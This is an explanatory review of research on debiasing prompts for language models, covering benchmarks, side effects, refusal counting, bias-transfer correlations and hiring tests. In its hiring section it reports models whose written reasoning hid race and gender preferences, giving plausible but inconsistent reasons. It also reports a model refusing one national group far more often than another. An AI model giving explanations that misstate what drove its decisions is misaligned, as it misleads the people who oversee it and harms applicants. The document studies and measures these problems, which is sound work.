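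Ordinary fairness benchmarks don't measure whether a model can tell when groups should be treated differently. In 32 of the 37 that the researchers reviewed, treating groups differently counted as a fault. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

### What debiasing prompts do to difference awareness

Wang and colleagues tested four debiasing prompts on three of their larger models. Two were short requests for an unbiased answer, and one told the model to answer again to remove bias. The fourth was a long warning that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and it fell much more on normative questions than on descriptive ones. For example, a model would correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when prompted to be fair, it would say that neither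 women nor men were.

The argument for caution doesn't cover this mistake. "Unknown" withholds a claim, while "neither group is overrepresented" makes a false one.

The one exception was a set of descriptive questions about asylum, where the prompts tended to help. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model told to be less biased may tend to grant one group's claim rather than deny both.

Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite approach, with three prompts that encouraged difference awareness. One stated that treating groups fairly doesn't mean treating them the same, and instructed the model to keep factual accuracy in mind. These prompts raised DiffAware on normative questions and changed little on descriptive ones. But CtxtAware generally fell, because the models also began to treat groups differently where they shouldn't. They conclude that a single prompt is unlikely to be enough for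 a model to recognize when different treatment is appropriate.

They ran these tests in late 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used the four normative sets on ten models, including three much newer ones. After a model's first answer, they added "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" and asked the question again. As a control, they also asked it again without the instruction. The table shows DiffAware (out of 100) for the control, followed by the score with the instruction:

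| Model | Harmful assumptions | Harmful phrases | Affirmative action | Cultural appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.5 → 0.0 | 18.6 → 8.9 | 63.1 → 4.8 | 28.0 → 2.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.7 → 6.5 | 50.2 → 26.0 | 46.0 → 20.4 | 63.6 → 24.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.4 → 39.4 | 54.7 → 50.5 | 14.8 → 5.1 | 67.8 → 28.4 |

(The control and another follow-up seem to have swapped labels in the paper's DiffAware results. The table corrects for this, which makes the scores agree with the paper's accuracy figures.)

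All twelve scores fell, so newer models still have the problem. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6-Luna had a perfect CtxtAware of 100 with the instruction by singling out a group in only 48 of 2,000 questions, all correctly, and treating the groups the same in the rest. The instruction came after a first answer here, and this order may have suggested to the model that its answer was biased, so the same words in a prefix might have a smaller effect.

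### Do models lack the ability or use an easier rule?

Zhang and colleagues dispute the idea that models lack difference awareness. A model has to work out whether a group difference matters and what follows from it. They argue that models replace this hard question with the easier question of which answer treats everybody the same. If they are right, a debiasing prefix would strengthen a shortcut that the model already tends to take.

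One test split the task into two steps. The model first read two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberties and the other about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, and said which one applied. It then answered the question. This procedure had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even against prompts that included two worked examples from the same set. Giving the principles without the separate first step worked less well.

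The gains look less impressive once the questions that call for equal treatment are included. These are averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Question set | DiffAware, one step | DiffAware, two steps | Accuracy on all questions, one step | Accuracy on all questions, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Harmful phrases | 24.1 | 53.2 | 60.0% | 71.9% |
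| Affirmative action | 56.8 | 85.0 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Cultural appropriation | 42.9 | 54.3 | 65.0% | 64.4% |

On the first two sets, the models improved at the task as a whole, which supports the view that they had an ability they weren't using. On affirmative action, DiffAware rose by 28 points but overall accuracy didn't change, so the models lost as much on one half of the questions as they gained on the other.

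The problem arose in the first step, where GPT-5.6-Luna chose the principle that favours different treatment for 96.7% of the affirmative action questions, although only half called for it. Most of the other models were similarly lopsided on at least one set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models still took the shortcut, but now in the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct principle, average accuracy on affirmative action rose to 77%, although a hint that the groups should be treated the same almost gives away the answer.

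They also looked for the shortcut inside seven open-weight models. They gave each model the same question with the correct principle and then with the wrong one, and recorded which neurons (individual units in the network) responded differently. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most associated with different treatment lowered accuracy on questions that called for different treatment by 14.2 percentage points on average. Switching off those most associated with equal treatment lowered accuracy on the other questions by 20.4 points. Switching off random sets of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When the models answered without a principle, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active group on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models.

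This shows that the neurons affect the answers, but the researchers found them by changing a label in the prompt, so some may respond to the words "liberty" and "difference" rather than to an idea of fairness. The models' behaviour also doesn't fit a universal shortcut. With no added text, six of the ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, wrongly singled out a group in more than half of the affirmative action questions that called for equal treatment. For these models, a prefix encouraging difference awareness would worsen an existing error, while a debiasing prefix would correct it but cause the opposite error.

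## Checking what else the prefix changes, and whether bias on the task changes

A claim that a debiasing prefix leaves a model "unchanged" can refer to three different things:

- **The model's weights.** These always stay the same, because a prefix only adds text to the input.
- **Its general ability**, including fluency, accuracy on ordinary questions and willingness to answer. This should stay the same, but whoever writes the prefix has to test it.
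- **Its bias on the practical task.** If this stays the same, the prefix has failed.

A debiasing prefix can change a model's abilities even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because it still affects the output. It also precedes every prompt, including the many that have nothing to do with social groups.

### Language, factual questions and toxicity

The best-known evidence that prefixes do little harm comes from Furniturewala and colleagues. Besides the language-modelling score from StereoSet, they measured toxicity, as well as the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

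| Model | Prefix | Language-modelling score | TruthfulQA | BoolQ | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 94.43 | 48.96 | 40.61 | |
| | Instruction | 94.80 | 42.72 | 43.76 | +5.41% |
| | Role | 95.23 | 45.78 | 39.95 | +8.28% |
| Mistral | None | 89.86 | 40.76 | 71.04 | |
| | Instruction | 91.23 | 24.48 | 70.58 | +19.62% |
| | Role | 92.24 | 33.17 | 69.36 | +1.68% |
| MPT-Instruct | None | 94.49 | 32.19 | 58.50 | |
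| | Instruction | 95.22 | 32.19 | 57.49 | +12.38% |
| | Role | 95.67 | 29.62 | 46.82 | +7.59% |
| Llama-2 | None | 91.69 | 39.78 | 34.89 | |
| | Instruction | 91.09 | 29.38 | 38.04 | −6.89% |
| | Role | 92.23 | 38.68 | 44.77 | −7.51% |

The language-modelling score rose in seven of the eight cases. Furniturewala and colleagues report an average increase of 0.61%, although the scores in the table show an average increase of about 0.85 points. The prefixes did not damage the models' basic grasp of language. But this is an easy test. A model passes an item just by assigning the lowest probability to the unrelated word, so it could become much worse at answering questions and still pass.

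Furniturewala and colleagues describe the results on the two question-answering benchmarks as competitive, but their appendix reports that prefixes lowered TruthfulQA scores by 15% on average. With the instruction prefix, Mistral answered 133 fewer of the 817 questions correctly. The paper's claim that its methods cause no loss on other tasks fits the multi-step methods better than the prefixes.

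The average score on BoolQ hardly changed, but with the role prefix MPT-Instruct fell 12 points and Llama-2 rose 10. Without a prefix, GPT-J and Llama-2 did worse than a coin toss, so changes in their scores may reflect a shift between "yes" and "no" answers more than a change in ability.

The toxicity score is the average probability, according to a hate-speech classifier, that a completion is toxic. It rose on every model except Llama-2. The largest rise, 19.62% on Mistral, was small in absolute terms, from 0.041 to 0.049. Still, a prefix against discrimination should lower the score. The list of sensitive attributes may lead a model to write about discrimination, and the classifier may give text a higher score because of that subject.

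### Answers to ordinary questions

A prefix can also affect answers to prompts where it isn't relevant. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, tested handwritten debiasing texts on Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and requests. With these texts, both open and closed models gave responses that other language models rated lower in quality.

One of these texts was "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." When this sentence came before the question "What is a credit card?", a model began to define a credit card but broke off to remark that Austin's job was unusual for a man. The answer's rating fell from 4 to 2. In another example, an answer about which sports three players play also mentioned Austin.

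A general request for fairness doesn't mention a specific person like Austin, so it may do less harm of this kind. A prefix still needs testing on ordinary prompts, because a test with only questions about social groups would not show that the model now talks about dental hygienists when someone asks about credit cards.

### Why studies disagree about side effects

Two studies measured side effects on Mistral with StereoSet's language-modelling score and got opposite results. The prefixes in the table raised the score, while the phrase that Yang, Zhan and colleagues added after each item lowered it sharply. The studies used different versions of Mistral, and only Yang, Zhan and colleagues asked the model to answer without bias, which it can do by giving an irrelevant answer.

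The effect of an instruction also depends on the task. *CogBias* (2026) tested instructions meant to reduce errors of judgement rather than social stereotypes. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on questions about the illusion of control but fell by 21 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards). The paper suggests that the instructions interfered with rules of thumb that were valid for some of the tasks. A study that covered only one kind of question could have found either a benefit or a serious loss.

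Newer models do not always lose ability. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice into instructions for models. One tells the model to recognise a stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong and replace it. When the prompt contained only such instructions, which is close to a debiasing prefix, Qwen3.5-27B did about as well on reasoning questions as without them. Adding one worked example lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B on Balanced COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect.

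Raj and colleagues plotted bias against reasoning accuracy for each method. Two existing methods that change the model's weights reached low bias only with much lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that some methods reduce bias by making the model give vague answers or refuse, which would also stop it from answering ordinary questions correctly.

A prefix could also affect how accurately a model explains its answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the facts that models cited in their explanations with the facts that changed their answers, and scored how well the two matched. Adding an anti-bias statement to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.75 to 0.61, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. The evidence for the GPT-3.5 drop is weak because the 90% intervals overlap widely, running from 0.42 to 1.00 without the statement and from 0.27 to 0.92 with it.

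### Refusals

Refusals can improve a bias score while making the service worse, much as "unknown" answers can on BBQ. Many evaluations discard refusals before scoring, and others count them as unbiased. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* how much these practices can hide. A prefix that increased refusals would create the same problem, though they did not test one.

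They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of questions concerned feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person. The other concerned actions, such as whether to help the person with housing. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused:

| Questions | Refusals, Americans | Refusals, North Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
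| Actions | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The researchers then scored the answers with seven tools, including word lists and four language models acting as judges. None of the tools detected the difference in refusals. Two of the judges flagged nearly everything as biased, and the other two rated most refusals as unbiased. Including refusals therefore made the treatment of North Koreans look better. On the feelings questions, one judge flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 3.78 times as often when they were included.

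A better judge would not solve the problem, because it evaluates one answer at a time and can't detect that the model refuses one group more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers given. They also suggest a separate count of answers that open with a disclaimer, since these are neither refusals nor plain answers.

Refusals are easy to miscount. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I can't" and also treated any response under 50 characters as a possible refusal. Their first search missed 20 refusals because Llama's responses used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the refusal rate for North Koreans on the action questions would have looked 1.15 times as high as for Americans instead of 1.76 times. A prefix that shortens answers could inflate the count, because more ordinary answers would fall under 50 characters,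 so someone needs to read a sample of the apparent refusals.

### Measuring the same bias with and without a task

A prefix with no side effects is still useless if the bias on the task stays the same. The most detailed evidence comes from *Bias after Prompting*, in which Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple studied bias transfer, which occurs when a model's underlying pattern of bias carries over to a task it is prompted to do. Earlier studies had mostly found little transfer, but they looked at older models that fill in missing words, retrained those models for the task, and often measured bias differently before and after retraining.

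Sivakumar and colleagues instead used one measure throughout. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains a pronoun and mentions two occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female in US labour statistics. The model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. The grammar determines the answer in only half of the sentences.

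For each of 40 occupations, they calculated

selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

If a model picks "the carpenter" 80% of the time with "he" and 30% with "she", the selection bias for carpenters is 50 percentage points. The researchers averaged the absolute values of the 40 results so that opposite skews wouldn't cancel out, which gave each model a single score, ideally 0.

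They first measured this underlying bias from how the model continued the text without a task prompt. They then measured bias with a multiple-choice task prompt, and again with a debiasing text added. The correlation shows how closely the 40 values on the task follow the 40 underlying values.

| Model | Underlying bias | Task, no prefix | Task, with prefix | Correlation, no prefix | Correlation, with prefix |
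|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 27.79% | 25.83% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 9.88% | 11.81% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 28.23% | 29.72% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 27.79% | 27.10% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The prefix lowered bias by only two points on Llama 3 8B, and bias rose slightly on Llama 3 70B and Falcon. Mistral's small improvement is doubtful because the paper reports the same baseline results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B, to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. The Llama 3 8B figures are more trustworthy because a separate control gave similar ones.

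In that control, the researchers put neutral sentences such as "all people are alive" in front of the prompt. Average bias on Llama 3 8B was 28.89%, so the words about fairness had a small effect beyond adding any words at all. But the researchers had tried eleven debiasing texts and reported the most effective one, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is.

The results also differed between the two kinds of sentence that the averages combine. On Llama 3 8B, bias fell from 48.69% to 42.19% on sentences where the grammar left the answer open, but rose from 7.30% to 9.47% on those where the grammar settled it. Bias on the settled sentences also rose on the other three models, and accuracy on them fell by one to two points on every model. This is a smaller version of the accuracy loss on BBQ's disambiguated questions.

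Other standard techniques did not do much better. Furniturewala and colleagues' prefixes, combined with a step where the model revises its answer, left Llama 3 8B's bias at about 28.5%. Reasoning step by step raised the model's bias to 34.41%. The choice of model mattered more, since Llama 3 70B without a prefix was far less biased than the other three models were with one. Similarly, in *RupeeBias*, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest bias whether or not the prompt asked for fairness.

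### Asserting the opposite stereotype

The researchers got a much larger effect by contradicting the stereotype outright, with sentences such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women". A stronger version replaced "most" with "all".

| Model | Bias, no prefix | Bias, "all" | Bias, "most" | Correlation, "all" | Correlation, "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79% | 18.05% | 9.33% | −0.62 | −0.47 |
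| Llama 3 70B | 9.88% | 28.96% | 18.12% | −0.80 | −0.74 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23% | 15.48% | 12.27% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.79% | 15.88% | 19.86% | −0.56 | −0.62 |

On Llama 3 8B, the "most" version cut bias by two thirds and slightly improved accuracy, from 94.93% to 96.03%. The "all" version lowered accuracy to 87.92%. Accuracy rose from 91.49% to 95.35% on sentences whose correct answer contradicted the stereotype, but fell from 98.38% to 80.48% on sentences whose correct answer fitted it, apparently because the model had started to follow the prefix over the sentence.

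The negative correlations mean the bias had partly reversed, so the model now tended to link women with the occupations it had previously linked with men. Llama 3 70B had little bias to begin with, but with the "all" version its bias was nearly three times as large and in the opposite direction.

It is doubtful whether these texts count as debiasing prefixes. The researchers seem to have inserted the occupations from each sentence into them, since they say they couldn't use the method on BBQ-lite, a reduced version of BBQ that didn't consistently provide information about the stereotype. If so, the text changed with every prompt and specified which way the model should correct. A fixed prefix can't do that, and it would be strange to place a false statement about drummers before every prompt in a real service.

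The method also lowered fluency. GPT-4's average rating of the responses, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.74 without debiasing to 4.53 with "most" and 4.31 with "all". Sivakumar and colleagues call this drop insignificant, but with more than 3,000 sentences and five runs of each, it is far too large to be chance. A user might still not notice it. They did not report a fluency score for the ordinary debiasing prefix.

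A multi-step method that first replaces loaded terms with neutral placeholders reduced bias further on Llama 3 8B, to 5.67%. On Falcon, it lowered bias to 17.98% but cut accuracy from 92.82% to 77.05%.

### Differences between attributes

WinoBias covers only gender, so Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on questions from BBQ-lite whose text contained the answer. They did not test the plain debiasing prefix on these questions. The closest method they tested was Furniturewala and colleagues' role prefix followed by a revision step.

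| Attribute | Correlation, no debiasing | Correlation, role and revision | Accuracy, no debiasing | Accuracy, role and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.99 | 87.72% | 81.55% |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.23 | 91.35% | 71.29% |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.67 | 76.51% | 57.60% |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 80.56% | 55.56% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 0.98 | 94.00% | 72.69% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.02 | 92.07% | 53.63% |

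For nationality, religion and sexual orientation, the correlation with the role prefix is too low to be conclusive. Accuracy fell by 20 to 38 points on the same questions, and a model that makes many more mistakes may lose its old pattern of bias simply because its answers have become more erratic. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the method broke the link with the underlying bias. The revision step may also have caused much of the drop in accuracy, so the drop can't be blamed on the prefix alone.

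The very high correlations for age mean less than they seem to, because the researchers compared only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. With two groups, a correlation close to 1 shows little beyond the fact that the same group stayed ahead in each run.

### What a high correlation can and cannot show

A correlation of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the bias remains. It measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope. If b is the underlying bias for an occupation and b′ is the bias on the task, then

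b′ = k × b + c

gives a correlation of exactly 1 for any positive k and any c. Here is an invented example with four occupations, where negative values mean a female skew:

| | Nurse | Teacher | Driver | Carpenter | Average size | Correlation with underlying bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying bias | −60 | −20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | |
| Shrunk to a tenth | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Shifted by 20 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1 |
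| Reversed | 60 | 20 | −20 | −60 | 40 | −1 |

A prefix that removed nine tenths of the bias would have the same correlation as one that removed none. The correlation also can't show whether a rule shrinks every skew by the same proportion or shifts every skew by the same amount, because both keep the values on a straight line.

This happened to a lesser extent in the real data. Llama 3 70B's bias fell from 21.96% to 9.88% with the task prompt alone, but the correlation was 0.94. On Llama 3 8B, 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the occupations with the most bias, lowered bias from 27.79% to 15.13%, and the correlation was still 0.91. So the size of the bias shows whether a prefix helped, and the correlation shows only whether the remaining bias follows the old pattern. The ordinary debiasing prefix barely changed either measure.

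Cao and colleagues also found that much of the pattern remained when they added their debiasing text, with at least moderate agreement between the results with and without it on most measures. The exceptions included ethnicity with education, where agreement was very low but the bias did not improve significantly, which suggests that a prefix can change the pattern of a bias without significantly reducing it.

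A high correlation also doesn't show that the underlying bias causes the bias on the task, and Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim that it does. The two measurements could match because both come from the same weights and sentences, and both largely follow the real gender split in these occupations. A causal test would change the underlying bias and check whether the bias on the task changed with it.

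The researchers did part of such a test on Mistral. They replaced the output of its ten most biased attention heads (components that decide which tokens to combine) with average values, which lowered the underlying bias from 34.06% to 26.95%. But they report this result only without the task prompt, so it is unknown whether bias on the task would also have fallen.

The suggestion that better reasoning helps models respond to debiasing prompts is also based on only four models. Llama 3 70B scored highest on a reasoning benchmark, but the placeholder method lowered its correlation only from 0.94 to 0.88. The same method lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69 for the weaker Llama 3 8B.

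### Evidence that associations do not always reach decisions

Other work finds almost no link between a model's associations with a group and its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some common and some typical of the upper class. When forced to guess a person's background from the surname alone, most models strongly associated the upper-class names with high status. The models also scored candidates in tasks such as choosing research fellows, using profiles that contained relevant evidence and differed only in the name.

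In five of the eight models, the name had practically no effect on the score. The results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for upper-class names. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, it was 0.07.

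The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model and used the same sentences both times, while Abdullah X compared a guess about status with a decision based on other evidence. Llama 3 8B's bias on WinoBias was also much smaller where the sentence settled the answer (7.30%) than where it did not (48.69%). If names have almost no effect on decisions, there is little variation for the strength of an association to predict.

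A lower score on an association test therefore can't replace a test of the task itself. A prefix might weaken an association that never affected the model's decisions, or change the decisions without changing the association.

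## Testing a prefix in hiring and other decisions about people

Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, and a biased decision does more direct harm than a stereotyped sentence. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the case and reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use the software. Tests with more realistic prompts mostly contradict early tests, which suggested that a sentence or two in the prompt could prevent such discrimination.

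### The early success

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that a plain request was enough to mitigate a language model's bias in simple decision tasks. The request told the model that it was "really important" that race, gender, age and other characteristics did not influence the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which reused their material, describes 116 scenarios of about a paragraph each, written by a language model and covering decisions such as whether to hire someone or give them credit. Versions of a scenario differed only in the person's demographic details, which were either stated or implied by a name and pronouns.

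A longer version of the prefix prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. Prohibiting both matters because *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists this work among the audits that found favouritism towards women and minorities.

Karvonen and Marks cite another 2023 study, in which Veldanda and colleagues changed the names on real résumés, as showing that prompts can mitigate race and gender bias. The study is weaker support than it seems, because Gao and colleagues report that the same team found no detectable race or gender bias, which would have left a prompt nothing to remove.

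### Adding the details of a real job

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four debiasing instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- the longer warning from Tamkin and colleagues, against discrimination in either direction;
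- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as job requirements that aren't really necessary;
- a statement of several paragraphs about fairness, which warns that favouring any group replaces one bias with another.

In the simple version of the test, the racial gap averaged two percentage points or less on all seven models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, without changing the instructions. The table shows the results with Meta as the company. Each figure is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

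| Model | Simple prompt, yes/no | Meta's details, yes/no | Meta's details, reasoning first | Reasoning first, "top 10%" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 | | |

(The paper's text gives 11 for Mistral, but its detailed results average 11.6.)

With yes/no answers, Meta's details produced a clear gap on all four models. The gap shrank when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It disappeared for Gemini, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates with every instruction, although the paper describes the gap as gone. The Claude figures can't be used to measure the effect of reasoning, because the yes/no results come from Claude 4 Sonnet and the results with reasoning come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

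The gaps grew again when the prompt limited acceptance to about the top 10% of candidates. On GPT-4o, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 4 percentage points to 5, while the average interview rate fell from about 80% to 20%. Black candidates had been 5% more likely than White candidates to get an interview, and with the limit they were 26% more likely.

Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, so they deleted it, but gaps of similar size remained. They also found biases in the same direction with General Motors, and with Palantir hiring in Texas.

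Part of the increase could come from the change in interview rates. When a model accepts nearly everyone, even a strong preference can produce only a small gap. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test, where the odds of an interview were about 1.2 times as high for Black candidates, and only 40% with Meta's details. At the lower rate, the same odds ratio would have produced a gap of about 4 points, but the actual gap was nearly 12. The added details therefore did strengthen the preference, but a simple test with a high acceptance rate also makes a model look fairer than it is.

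### No instruction worked best on every model

The averages hide large differences between the four instructions. These are the racial gaps with Meta's details and yes/no answers:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 1.3 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Warning about both directions | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Hidden assumptions | 9.6 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
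| Long statement on fairness | 8.3 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 13.0 |

The legal reminder left the smallest gap on GPT-4o and the largest on Claude. The warning about both directions did much better than the others on Mistral but was nearly the worst on Gemini. Each figure comes from only about 220 to 240 pairs of candidates, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The long statement still left gaps of 8 to 13 points, although it describes the exact fault these models had: that a language model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

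### Written reasoning did not reveal the bias

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor, even in conditions with significant gaps between groups.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. They examined the 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's identity changed the decision, and again found no mention of race or gender. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, which described a military career. It wrote that Williams's skills were transferable, but that Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep him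 out of the top tier. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

### A direct comparison with no instruction

Karvonen and Marks published no results from runs without a debiasing instruction. Their results show that large gaps can exist despite an instruction, but the gaps might have been even larger without one. Likewise, the models in their simple test may have been fair without the instruction.

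In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. In one condition, the evaluation guidelines began with an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

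Without the instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé, and with it the gap was 0.137 points. In the main statistical model, the instruction's estimated effect on the gap was −0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to 0.021. The instruction may therefore have removed up to about two fifths of the gap, or widened it slightly.

The paper concludes that the instruction failed on all five models, which is a little too strong. The standardised effect of gender fell by about a quarter on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by almost half on DeepSeek-V3, where it was already small. On Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.07 to 0.13. The intervals overlap, so none of these changes is certain. Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested only one wording.

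Removing the names instead eliminated almost the whole gap. This was inevitable, because the male and female versions of each prompt differed only in the name. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests.

Real résumés contain other signs of group membership. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models Singaporean résumés that omitted names but listed languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The models identified ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy, and they ranked résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men highest. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that Mistral favoured members of alumni groups from historically Black colleges by almost 8 points on average, despite the four debiasing instructions.

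### When an instruction makes the model reject or accept everyone

Debiasing instructions had their worst results with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested both models on university admissions and hiring decisions. Each admissions profile gave a grade average, the numbers of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters, and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

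Their measure, BiasScore, compares the decisions on one profile under names from all four groups:

BiasScore = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. A profile contributes 0 if the model makes the same decision for all four names, and 50, the maximum, if it accepts two and rejects two.

The researchers put each debiasing text at the end of the prompt, so these were suffixes. The admissions results were as follows, with acceptance rates calculated from the changes that the paper reports:

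| Added text | Gemma, BiasScore | Gemma, accepted | LLaMA, BiasScore | LLaMA, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 14.2 | 52% |
| "Do not discriminate …" | 19.6 | 30% | 0.9 | 99% |
| The same, adding "illegal and unethical" | 23.1 | 42% | 0.1 | 100% |
| "It is very important …" | 5.5 | 4% | 0.0 | 100% |
| The same, with "very" four times | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Rejection of affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 16.5 | 80% |

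The two plain instructions not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias by 45% and 70%. The "very important" versions appeared to reduce bias only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. On LLaMA, most of the prefixes brought the bias score close to 0 by making the model accept nearly everyone.

An invented example shows why the score falls. Suppose a model judges ten profiles, each under four names. Without a prefix, it accepts three profiles under every name, rejects three under every name, and accepts the other four only when the name is White or Asian. With one prefix, it accepts a single profile under a White name and rejects everything else. With another, it rejects every profile under every name.

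| | No prefix | Nearly all rejected | All rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with a White name | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accepted with a Black name | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gap | 40 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| BiasScore | 20 | 4.3 | 0 |

Both measures fall by at least three quarters in the middle column, yet the only successful applicant is White. In the last column, both measures are perfect, but the model is useless. Nguyen and Tan avoid this problem by reporting the change in the acceptance rate next to every score.

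These two models are far smaller than those employers are likely to use, and Ganguli and colleagues found that instructions began to work only at 22 billion parameters. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about measurement than as a prediction of how a large model will respond.

### Opposite biases in hiring and pay

Another difficulty is that the same model can favour women in one decision and men in the next, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026) shows. The study tested seven models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 résumés from 24 fields. The models are old because the experiments come from a 2024 thesis. Each model rated how qualified the candidate was, decided whether to hire them and set their pay.

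Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé. But most of the models offered women less money. A prefix that pushed decisions in favour of women would reduce the pay gap but increase the hiring gap.

The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. One added the sentence "You must uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" and a request to evaluate everyone fairly. The other asked the model to give a reason for its answer. Neither consistently reduced bias. Both worked best on the pay question, the only one where the bias favoured men, as would happen if the changes shifted answers in women's favour.

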